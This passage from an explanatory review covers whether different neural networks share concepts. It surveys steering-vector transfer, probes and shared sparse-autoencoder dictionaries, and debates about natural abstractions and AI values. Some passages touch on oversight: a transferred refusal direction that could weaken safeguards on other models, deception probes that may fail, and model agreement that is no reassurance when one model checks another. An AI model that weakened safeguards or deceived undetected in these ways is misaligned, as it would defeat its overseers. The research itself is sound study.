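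The direction changed Qwen's answers about the object, not just the word it used. Murphy and Brostow asked questions that didn't name the object, such as whether it had wheels or could fly. When the two objects had different answers, the steered model gave the new object's answer 74% of the time. Writing the new object's name in the prompt produced that answer at most 21% of the time. But the direction also made Qwen name the new object in 26% of tests with a plain grey image, so part of the effect is that Qwen becomes more likely to say the word whatever the image shows.

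Qwen had learned from images paired with text, which might have given it the connection between the two. Murphy and Brostow therefore tested 19 image classifiers that had learned, without any text, to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. Directions from language models still multiplied the odds of the intended class by about 20. On a logarithmic scale, this is only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own directions, and transfer from classifiers to language models reached 20%. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes, such as other breeds of dog when the target was one breed. The target rose more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. The directions therefore carry mostly the broad category from one kind of model to the other.

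This is some of the better evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, because the classifiers and the language models shared no training data. It also fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the shared categories have ordinary names. But people chose those 1,000 classes and labelled the photographs, so both kinds of model could have learned human categories from their training data.

Murphy and Brostow also tested DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from photographs without labels. They kept these networks fixed, trained a simple classifier on top of each, and computed class directions in the same way. The directions matched those of language models less well (a neighbour score of 0.140) than when they randomised the network's layers (0.174), and larger networks did worse. Yet the networks' ordinary representations of the photographs resembled those of language models, with a score of 0.215.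 The networks had thus learned which things are alike, but their class directions didn't show the same similarity in how internal changes affect the output. Training toward human labels may produce that similarity.

The video network V-JEPA 2 also learned without labels, but directions transferred between it and video models trained with labels as easily as between two such models. Its developers had added a more powerful classifier and trained that classifier on actions labelled by people, so labels were still involved, though they had not shaped the underlying network.

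In the video tests, a convolutional network agreed with the transformers at least as strongly as the transformers agreed with one another, unlike the ResNet predictor in Li and colleagues' simulated environments. Networks with very different architectures can therefore converge, at least when they learn the same labelled task.

### Reading a concept and changing it

A direction that detects a concept well may be a poor one for steering. Suppose two numbers in a model's state are both higher by 1, on average, when an answer is true than when it is false. Apart from this difference, the first has a variance of 1, while the second also depends on the topic and has a variance of 100. The average difference between true and false answers is (1, 1), but if the two numbers vary independently, the best probe weights them 1 and 0.01 because the second is noisier. Adding (1, 0.01) to the state would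 leave out most of the change in the second number, which later layers might depend on.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this in three models of about 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared a whole range of directions given by

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the average difference, Σ records how the states vary among examples of the same kind, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives something close to the best probe, and a very large λ gives the average difference. In the example above, λ = 100 gives weights of 1 and about 0.5. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each push so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

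For both truthfulness and the sentiment of reviews, the best probe was never the best steering direction. The best truthfulness probes ranked a true answer above a false one about 96% of the time, but steering with directions at or near the best probe had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the average difference. The average difference was a worse probe. In Gemma, it ranked a true answer above a false one only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, yet it still steered the model. Good probes and good steering directions differed at nearly every layer tested.

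They then transferred both kinds of direction between the models, using maps fitted on ordinary text without concept labels. The table shows the range across the six possible transfers for each concept. The third concept, "unknown", marks questions that a model couldn't answer correctly in several attempts.

| Concept | Share of above-chance accuracy that a carried probe kept | Share of steering effect that a carried average difference kept |
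|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| Unknown | 89–96% | 30–79% |

Probes seem to transfer better than steering directions, but the two columns measure different things and the gap is probably smaller than it looks. When a probe is nearly perfect, it can lose much of its ability to separate two groups while its accuracy hardly falls. On a scale without this ceiling, the transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65 to 79% of their original score, and they still did better than steering in nine of twelve cases. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment much less well than ordinary text, which could explain part of the steering loss.

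A direction carried over from another model can steer the receiving model without resembling its own direction. Sentiment directions carried into Gemma were nearly at right angles to Gemma's own average-difference direction but had about 70% of its effect. A direction that carries over can also apply to different cases in each model. The sets of questions that the three models couldn't answer overlapped only moderately, as expected for a concept about a model's own knowledge.

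These results give some support to the idea that interpretability tools carry over between models, though the evidence is clearer for reading a concept than for changing it. They don't distinguish between the Platonic and natural abstraction hypotheses. All three models learned from human text, and the study doesn't test whether "truthful" is a natural latent or just a pattern useful to all three.

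### Matching inputs and named concepts

Every transfer in these studies required fitting a map between the models before their agreement could be used. Fitting the map requires inputs or outputs that both models share. Sadeghi and Becker used thousands of ordinary sentences. Murphy and Brostow matched words, but they could use only 13,369 of the 40,000 most common English words because every model had to represent each word as a single token. It is less obvious what the matching pairs would be for a language model and a system that controls a robot arm.

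Evidence from transfer, like evidence from interpretable features, is also limited to concepts that people already have names for. Researchers can test whether a direction for "elephant" transfers because they know which outputs to look for afterwards. A map fitted on ordinary text could transfer a direction for a concept that people don't have, but nobody would know which outputs would count as success.

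### From elephants to deception

The Jacobian method finds the direction that makes a model more likely to output a given word, so an elephant direction is easy to define. For "deceptive", the method would find the direction that makes a model more likely to talk about deception. But a model can deceive someone without mentioning deception, so this direction could transfer perfectly to another model and still be useless for detecting whether that model is honest.

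To find a steering direction for a behaviour, researchers have to collect examples with and without it and take the average difference in the model's activations. The resulting direction is often unreliable even within one model. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality in a Llama 2 model. Steering worked more reliably when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. It may be less reliable for deception, since flattering a user, hiding a motive and inventing a source could involve quite different internal changes.

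Some tests have been more relevant to safety. Bello and colleagues transferred a direction that affects whether a model refuses harmful requests between the two Gemma models, and it worked about as well as the receiving model's own direction. This is useful for studying safeguards on a small model, but it also suggests that a way of weakening them on one model could work on another. In multiple-choice tests of attitudes and behaviour, the transferred directions mostly had similar effects to the larger model's own. One question asked whether the model would agree that it could pursue its goals better in secret. Changing the model's answer would not necessarily change whether it would act secretly.

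Murphy and Brostow transferred steering directions for seven character traits between chat models from different families, using a rotation fitted only on words unrelated to the traits. For every trait they could test, the transferred direction shifted the receiving model's behaviour the intended way. On average, the transferred directions had 57% of the effect of the model's own. Directions for behaviour can therefore transfer partly between families, but less completely than the names of objects.

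Truthfulness is the closest of these concepts to deception, and steering for it lost more in transfer than steering for sentiment did. Sadeghi and Becker's examples are true and false answers to a fixed set of questions. Even a probe that separated them perfectly would not be a deception detector, because a model can give a false answer that its internal information supports, or mislead someone with statements that are all true. Sadeghi and Becker also built and tested the directions on the same dataset, and they note that truthfulness probes can generalise poorly to other datasets.

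None of these studies tested whether a probe for deliberate deception still works when moved to another model. Researchers would first need cases in which they knew each model was deceiving someone, and a probe that detected new kinds of deception in the original model. They could then fit the map between the models on unrelated text and check whether the probe detected deception in the second model, including kinds not used to build the probe.

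## Building one feature dictionary for many models

In transfer studies, researchers move one direction at a time between models, and they choose the directions in advance. A feature dictionary is meant to list all the directions a model uses, including ones nobody thought to look for. Researchers now build and label a new dictionary for almost every model they study, so a single dictionary that fitted many models would save a lot of work.

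### From an internal state to a list of features

The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that researchers train on a model's internal states. Its encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a score for the current state. In the common TopK version, it then sets all but the k highest scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

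z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the model's state, z is the list of scores and ĥ is the reconstruction. The columns of W_dec are the features' directions, and the two b terms are fixed shifts. Training adjusts both parts to bring ĥ close to h. For the language model GPT-2, whose states have 768 numbers, a dictionary might have 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time.

Suppose a state has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "beach" and (−0.71, −0.71) for "snow". For the state (2, 0.1), an encoder that takes inner products gives scores of 2, 0.1 and −1.49. If k is 1, the encoder keeps only the highest score, which is for "dog", and the reconstruction is (2, 0). People or another language model name the features later by looking at the texts on which each one scores highest.

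A common dictionary would be stronger evidence for shared concepts than a matching kernel, which can't show which directions a model uses as features. Sparsity can help identify them. Replacing the "dog" and "beach" directions with the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) would leave the kernel unchanged, but a state with only a dog would then need two features instead of one. So if sparse autoencoders trained separately on two models found the same features, both models would seem to divide the world into the same concepts. This is close to the universality claim of Olah and colleagues, and we would expect it if natural abstractions are discrete, as Wentworth argues.

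### Three attempts at a common list

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on four language models with one to two billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so the models share the numbering of the features but no weights. If feature 12 means "dog" in one model, it should mean "dog" in all of them.

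During training, all four models receive the same text. Half of the time, the sum of their encoders' scores determines the 128 active features, after a correction that stops any one model from dominating. The rest of the time, one randomly chosen model's scores determine the features for all four. Each decoder must then reconstruct its own model's state from that model's scores and also from every other model's scores.

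The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' states, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. To measure agreement, Ognev and colleagues selected features using each model's states alone and checked whether the same feature rose and fell together in different models. The median correlation was 0.785. When they trained separate dictionaries and paired each feature with its best match in another model, the median was about 0.45. On an average token, 59 of the 128 features selected were the same in all four models, compared with about three expected by chance.

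The features' effects on output were less similar across models, and a score measuring these effects correlated at only 0.48 between models. A feature may therefore respond to the same thing in two models but affect their outputs differently. Similarly, a "dog" direction carried into another model mostly brought out that model's own associations.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, aligned the models before training any dictionary. They gave each of four models a small adapter that translates its states into a common space of 3,072 dimensions, and another that translates them back. They trained the adapters to preserve each model's information, to allow one model's state to be reconstructed from another's, and to place different models' states for the same text near each other. They then froze the space and trained a single sparse autoencoder on states from all four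 models, without labels showing which model each state came from.

They measured the overlap between the features active in two models on the same text by dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. The averages were 0.59 to 0.61, compared with about 0.001 expected by chance. Since 32 features are active in each model, an overlap of 0.6 means the two have 24 in common. They added a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, after freezing the space and did not use it to train the dictionary, but its overlap with the others was just as high.

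However, OLMo's adapter had learned to match the average of the other models' positions, so its features could be expected to match too. Kim and colleagues had also selected the models, keeping the four of nine candidates whose states a linear map could connect closely to Llama's. With that map, they could pick out the matching text from among 4,096 at least 98.6% of the time for these four models, but less than 5% of the time for the other five. One of the rejected models was a Gemma 3, but Ognev and colleagues fit a smaller Gemma 3 into their dictionary, so a model that fails the linear test may still have many of the same features.

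The common dictionary also lost information that the models use. Replacing a model's state with the common dictionary's reconstruction raised the model's next-token loss by 0.19 to 0.40 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Using the reconstruction from a dictionary trained on that model alone raised the loss by 0.06 to 0.13 nats.

*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) reuses an existing dictionary instead of training a new one. Its "atlas" is a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features that already have labels. The researchers ran 500,000 texts through Gemma and a new model, then looked for the map that best connected the new model's activations to the atlas. The most successful kind of map was a rotation, or the closest equivalent when the two spaces differed in size.

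Puri and colleagues mapped 100 random atlas features into each new model and checked whether the resulting directions picked out the same texts. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was between 0.36 and 0.49 across the models, compared with 0.046 for chance. They also tested 454 neurons in a Llama model that already had reliable descriptions. They wrote texts about what each neuron responds to, found the matching atlas features, and mapped those back to Llama. The right neuron nearly always ranked first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 out of 1. The much lower precision in the first test suggests that neurons with reliable descriptions are easier to match than a typical feature.

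This method is less able to force agreement, because the atlas was finished before the new model was added and a rotation can't stretch anything to fit. But it can map a concept into a model that doesn't represent that concept as a unit, as when it maps Alice's half of the ring of hues into Bob's model.

### Different lists from the same model

Dictionaries trained separately on one model should agree better than dictionaries trained on different models. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that even dictionaries trained on the same model agreed poorly. The two autoencoders in each comparison received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a pair as shared if it appeared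 both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary responded to short strings of letters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the first dictionary would have no reason to doubt the citation feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's states, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

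Dictionaries trained on more data share more features, but in the experiments so far many features still differ. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one TopK variant, the share of features with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller budgets, so two dictionaries can reconstruct a model's activations almost equally well with mostly different features.

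In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. They matched features by decoder direction alone, which is a looser criterion. About 52% of features were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. As training data increased to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

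The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones.

The region that the unstable features occupied was also more reproducible than the features themselves. The main directions that summarised one run's unstable features worked almost as well for another run's, so the features of the two runs seemed to span the same region along different axes. But the region was large, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the full space, so sharing it leaves much about the individual features undetermined.

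### What the instability means for natural abstractions

These results are a problem for anyone hoping to read natural abstractions off a dictionary, since even very different minds should share those abstractions. Two autoencoders with the same design, trained on the same data to describe the same model, can differ in more than half of their features. A dictionary that changes with the random seed can't be the list of natural abstractions, even if its features always span the same space. The stable features are better candidates, but they could also be stable because all the autoencoders share a bias.

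The instability also makes it harder to compare models. If separately trained dictionaries for Llama and Qwen don't match, the models might have different concepts, or the dictionaries might have failed to find the same ones. Ognev and colleagues found that separate dictionaries had a median correlation of about 0.45 between models, but two dictionaries for the same Qwen model reached only 0.77. Much of the shortfall from a perfect match therefore occurs even when the model is the same. The rest could reflect real differences between the models, or layers that don't quite correspond. This split is rough, because the same-model comparison used only one pair of runs on one model.

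### Whether the tool or the model is at fault

A defender of universal features can answer that the model has a definite list of features and sparse autoencoders are unreliable at finding it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) formalize this reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each state is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and that every combination of K features occurs with enough variety. They prove that the list is then essentially unique. No other dictionary can describe every state exactly with fewer than K features at a time, and any shorter dictionary that describes every state exactly must use at least 2K features for some states.

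In their example, a person sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree alone, which takes the combined word plus another word for "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better once the two occur apart.

Real dictionaries are probably much shorter than the true list. Peng and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, a short dictionary still recovers the features most common in its training data, and a longer one adds rarer features. They tested this on two models that turn text into vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, an older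 method that finds the directions of greatest variance, usually produced no shared features and never more than 15%.

Researchers had noticed that a broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. According to Peng and colleagues, the theory also predicts that the broad feature should return once the dictionary has room for both levels. The broad feature did return in some of their tests on word prefixes, places and species.

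These results make a definite list of features more plausible, at least for common ones. But 30% of the features in the smaller dictionaries did not persist, and the theorem would give a unique list for each model, though not necessarily the same list for every model. The assumption about combinations also fails for mutually exclusive concepts, such as hues.

Ghosh and colleagues proved a theorem that helps separate the two explanations. With unlimited data, a dictionary trained on a random part of the data will match one trained on all of it, provided training finds an optimal solution and all optimal solutions contain the same features. If the dictionaries don't match because training got stuck before reaching an optimal solution, the tool is at fault. If several sets of features are equally good, better training won't help, and the model may have no single set to find.

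Gerasimov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, building states of 32 numbers from 100 features. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the autoencoders recovered them almost perfectly in every run. The other 20 all lay in one plane, and each reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Autoencoders can therefore miss real features that are crowded together. But a model that stored hues on a ring would also put many directions in one plane, and different runs would then divide the circle in different, equally good ways. Instability alone therefore doesn't show whether an autoencoder is missing separate features or dividing up a continuous one.

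Changing the autoencoder while keeping the model fixed is more informative. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of autoencoder on the same GPT-2 layer. The ReLU type penalizes large scores but doesn't fix the number of active features, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

| Type | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
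|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU dictionaries are by far the most stable, but this may be because they leave the difficult part of the states unexplained. The dictionaries in the last two rows make a fairer comparison because they explain the same amount of variance. JumpReLU has about a third as many unstable features as the other, so at least some of the instability comes from the method used to build the dictionary.

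Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs, built a new dictionary from the most stable ones and trained it briefly. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, so a more reproducible dictionary was possible even though single runs had not produced it. During the brief training, however, some features drifted back towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

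Researchers can test whether a feature's stability depends on what the model learned by training autoencoders on a model with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatically written explanations of the features could still score well, so a convincing explanation is weaker evidence that a feature is real than its reappearance across runs.

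### How joint training can force a common list

Training one dictionary on several models avoids the mismatch between separate runs, but it can also create agreement that the models didn't have. Suppose two models both arrange hues in a circle. Dictionaries trained separately might divide the circle into features at different places. A joint dictionary would divide it at the same places for both models, because its training loss is lower when the same features activate for both. The agreement scores would be high even though nothing in either model singles out that division.

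Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly rewards two of their three signs of sharing, namely choosing the same features and giving them correlated scores. The third, whether a feature's description still fits in another model, was not a training target. They also froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for each model they added. The frozen dictionary explained 97% as much variance as the model's own dictionary for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different architecture, and 101% as much for Hunyuan-1.8B. This is better evidence of sharing because the new models had no influence on the dictionary. But the new encoders and decoders were also trained using the features that the original models had selected for each text.

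An older kind of joint dictionary, the *crosscoder*, forces agreement more directly by summing the outputs of all the models' encoders into one list of scores. Dhimoila and colleagues found that a crosscoder's separate encoders generally couldn't translate between models or produce matching concepts when used alone. They also tested whether people could see the effect of alignment training. Participants looked at the images that most strongly activated a feature and chose which of two other sets showed its counterpart in another representation. Their odds of choosing correctly were 2.75 times as high for well-aligned features as for features from dictionaries trained without alignment. People can therefore recognise the matches, but many of those matches might not have appeared without alignment training.

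A more decisive test would be to train the joint dictionary several times from different starting weights and compare the features. If the models determine the features, each run should find mostly the same ones. If joint training only coordinates an arbitrary choice, the models would still share features within each run, but those features would change from one run to the next. Ognev and colleagues report that the variance explained by three runs matched to within 0.003, but this doesn't establish that the runs found the same features. Ghosh and colleagues showed that dictionaries can reconstruct states about equally well and still contain different features.

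## Whether reasoning, goals and values converge too

Training rewards a network for predicting data and completing tasks. On a deflationary reading of the convergence results, networks therefore need to share only the structure that helps them do this. A burglar and a night watchman both benefit from knowing which window is unlocked, and their mental maps of a building will become more alike as they learn it better, but their plans for the night need not. Similarly, two networks could agree on which animals are dogs but reason about dogs or treat them differently.

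The deflationary reading explains why agreement between models rises with their performance on benchmarks. It doesn't rule out shared values, because a network that predicts human writing has to model what people care about. But the network might represent those values only as facts about people, without adopting them as its own.

### Agreement on problems that models fail

In *Convergence Without Understanding* (May 2026), Usama and Chang tested whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 800 problems to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The problems were split equally between mathematics, science, common sense and questions that invite a popular misconception. They recorded each model's internal state at the last token of each problem and measured how similar the states were using CKA, which compares whole tables of similarities. For some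 comparisons they also reported a nearest-neighbour score.

| What they compared | CKA | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that 0 to 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Problems that 10 to 14 models solved | 0.830 | 0.584 |
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 | – |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 | – |
| Untrained networks | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained networks | 0.612 | 0.435 |

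The models were most alike on problems they mostly failed. If similarity came from modelling reality correctly, we would expect the opposite. The difference was about as large in two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters (0.901 against 0.839). It was larger in four models without instruction tuning, whose similarity fell steadily from 0.962 on problems none of them solved to 0.827 on problems all of them solved.

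Usama and Chang's proposed explanation involves attention, the mechanism that sets how much information a transformer takes from each earlier token. In the six models they checked, attention was more evenly spread on problems that fewer models solved. Evenly spread attention gives something close to an average of the whole text, which would be similar in any model. On problems that models can solve, each may focus on different words. The evidence is only a moderate correlation, between 0.41 and 0.48 in strength.

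The results also vary widely between subjects. Similarity was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 on the misconception questions and only 0.007 in common sense, but it was lower by 0.122 in mathematics. These four differences average about 0.02, less than a third of the overall difference of 0.067, so part of the overall difference may come from which subjects the hard problems belong to. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is an exception because it allows few correct methods, which would force successful models to work in similar ways. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result, and predict that formal logic should behave the same way.

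Models can also make the same mistake because they have learned the same thing. If human writing often repeats a myth, several models may represent the myth accurately and give the same wrong answer. They would then agree because they had accurately modeled what people write, even where it is false.

### Before and after the decision

Usama and Chang located the decision by training probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. They split each model's layers at the first layer where a probe beat chance. Similarity was far lower after the split in nearly every pair of models. They conclude that interpretability findings about how models read a problem should carry over to other models, while findings about how models reach an answer mostly won't.

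The size of this drop is uncertain. The paper also gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision, so the result seems to depend heavily on how the layers are grouped. Murphy and Brostow compared the directions that make models say particular words and found the opposite trend, with the highest agreement in the late layers. The study also recorded internal states only before the models began to answer. A model that solves a mathematics problem step by step does much of its reasoning while writing, and these measurements can't show whether two models would write similar steps.

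Usama and Chang then asked whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict one model's correct answers predicted another's with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger test. Usama and Chang conclude that this shared information has little influence on models' answers.

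That is a weak test of whether models use shared concepts, because a model could contain information about whether it will be right without using that information to answer. Cheng and colleagues tested this more directly by transferring representations of countries between models. The second model's answer often changed to match the transferred country, so at least some shared representations affect answers.

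### Why untrained networks can be more alike

Two untrained networks have random weights, but they can look similar because they receive the same text and both preserve information about which words the problems share. Training then changes each network differently. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity between language models comes from their common architecture, and that training makes them less similar overall.

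This result is a good reason to distrust raw similarity scores between models of the same kind. Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA is also high when there are few inputs and long vectors, but the neighbour scores here support the same conclusion. The result is weaker evidence against comparisons between photographs and captions, because an untrained vision network and an untrained language model have no shared words or pixels to pass on.

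The Platonic hypothesis also predicts that, among trained models, the more capable ones will be more alike. A single comparison between trained and untrained networks doesn't test that, because similarity could fall early in training and rise later, as it often did among the simulated-world predictors of Li and colleagues.

Usama and Chang say that their results limit the scope of the Platonic hypothesis but do not refute it. Some people base a safety argument on the hypothesis, reasoning that models that agree are probably converging on the truth. The results weaken that argument more than they weaken the hypothesis itself. Several models can have very similar internal states and all be wrong, so a team that uses one model to check another can't treat their similarity as reassurance.

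### Alignment by default

Values are harder to study than reasoning because there are no known correct answers to check against. *Alignment By Default* extends Wentworth's point about trees to people, arguing that a perfect molecular simulation of a person would contain that person's values but wouldn't show which part of the simulation they were. Aiming an AI at human values requires being able to identify them.

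Real networks have to summarise, and Wentworth expects "human" to be a useful summary, just as "tree" is. The summary "tree" includes information about a tree's branching pattern, and he suggests that "human" similarly includes information about a person's values. A network trained only to predict might therefore represent human values in some simple form, perhaps as a direction in its activations.

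The next step is to train the network on feedback about what people want. Feedback is always an imperfect stand-in for values, since people sometimes approve of an answer because it looks good. But if the feedback is noisy and the network already has a compact representation of what people want, using that representation may be the easiest way to predict the feedback. The network might then never learn the more complicated process that produced the ratings, including the raters' mistakes.

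For this to work, the feedback has to be good enough to single out human values but too poor for the network to learn the rating process in detail. Wentworth concedes that there may be no feedback that meets both conditions. He gave the first step a 70% chance of success, and the second a 10 to 20% chance if the first succeeds. Together these give a 7 to 14% chance, which fits his overall estimate of about 10%. The approach is attractive because an AI that has a basically correct model of human values, and the goal of pursuing them, could design its successors without compounding small errors in its own values.

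Wentworth later corrected a common reading of the 70%. He said it was about the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, and covered both the claim that these are natural abstractions and the natural abstraction hypothesis itself. He had since raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they vary so much between cultures. The correction matters because the original post refers to a simple embedding of "human values".

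Two people who disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety still need roughly the same concept of liberty to have the argument. An AI could share that concept and still weigh liberty against safety in a way that neither person would accept.

### Aiming a model at one of its own concepts

In *The Plan*, Wentworth proposes using such concepts deliberately. Researchers would first learn enough about abstraction to make interpretability reliable. They would then look through an AI's concepts for a good target and "Retarget the Search", connecting the AI's general problem-solving process to that target. *The pointer resolution problem* (2026) lists the steps as finding the concept, finding the search process, and rewiring the process to work toward the concept. The target could be human values, or something narrower such as what the user intends.

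*The pointer resolution problem* warns that even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is partly true, the concepts a model needs for its training objective may be too fuzzy to serve as targets. A model might distinguish kind from unkind replies well enough to predict conversations but have no definite concept of kindness for situations that nobody has written about. An intensive search for the kindest possible action would probably end up in those situations.

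The plan also assumes that an AI has a search process that someone can redirect. One critic doubts that the systems we care about will have one, and prefers methods that can use weaker tools. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and one could point out that the other appears to be thinking about synthesising pathogens. That would be useful even if researchers understood very little else about either system.

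### Love, humour and how values extend

A reader of *The Plan* raises another objection. He or she accepts that natural abstractions exist but thinks that many of the concepts people value, such as "love" and "humour", depend on having a human mind and may come much less naturally to an AI. Larger models show some signs of this gap. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that they matched human ratings of word meaning better than smaller models did on most dimensions, but not on emotion or animacy (whether something is alive).

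Even so, people are part of an AI's environment, so a capable system would benefit from learning what makes them laugh. It could have an accurate concept of humour without finding anything funny. The ratings show only that scale hasn't yet closed the gap on emotion, which could have causes other than the kind of mind a model has.

The same reader makes a second argument, which this reply does not answer. People will decide what to value as they learn more and think harder, and how they decide may depend on how their minds work. An AI could therefore share all our current concepts and still extend our values to new cases differently than we would. To avoid this, researchers could aim the AI at *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. But the reader doubts that an AI would form such a complicated concept without being taught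 it, or that anyone would know how to aim a search process at it.

A second reader of *The Plan* argues that values are spread throughout a mind, so there may be no single place to put a new goal. The reader imagines editing the brain of a clever person who will live comfortably on an island for 50 years, to make them spend much of that time on one hard problem in number theory. Sooner or later the person will ask, "Why am I doing this?" Removing the ability to ask such questions would probably also damage the ability to choose useful side problems, which solving the original problem requires. False memories of a promised reward might work, but setting up a real reward would be simpler.

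A third reader points out that people can plan for goals they don't have. If you planned how to become a champion sailor, your plan wouldn't be much worse than your plans for things you want. Planning ability therefore seems easy to redirect, at least briefly. The second reader agrees that an edit might work for ten minutes but doubts it would last for decades, because old habits and principles would return. After some hours of thought, this reader became slightly more optimistic about well-defined research problems, but not about making an AI pursue human values through unlimited future growth.

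### Whether goodness is a natural abstraction

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes concepts that learners happen to share from concepts that the world determines, and applies this distinction to goodness. Some people believe that training gave Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, a fairly general concept of good. If the concept of good is natural, the prospects for leaving important decisions to AI are better. People could even create a danger by retraining a good system to serve narrower goals.

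But models might share our concept of goodness only within a narrow range of training conditions. The post compares this to image classifiers that agree with people about apples until someone optimises the image. A model's idea of a good action could match ours in nearly every conversation but diverge from it when a powerful system searches for the action that best fits the model's idea. On this view, a model can be sincerely good in ordinary use but unsafe as the only guide for a much stronger system. Further reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, could push the model out of the range where its concept agrees with ours. The post's author does not know which of these possibilities is true.

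Readers disagreed about which agents would share the concept of "good". One guessed that it isn't natural for all kinds of agents, but might be for agents that have to predict people. Another said that human moral instincts evolved in intelligent primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. On this view, different human cultures would converge on similar ideas of goodness, but intelligent insects that lived in colonies of close relatives might not share them.

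A reply to this comment distinguished moral instincts from moral concepts. People are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic, yet they understand both ideas. A model might likewise understand human goodness well from reading extensively about it, whatever its training inclines it to do. The argument from evolution therefore bears more on whether an AI will be motivated by goodness than on whether it can recognise goodness.

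### Do preferences grow more alike with scale?

To find out whether language models have consistent preferences, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 of them to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it, with some random variation. If outcomes x and y have average utilities μ(x) and μ(y) and variances σ²(x) and σ²(y), the probability that the model prefers x is

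P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

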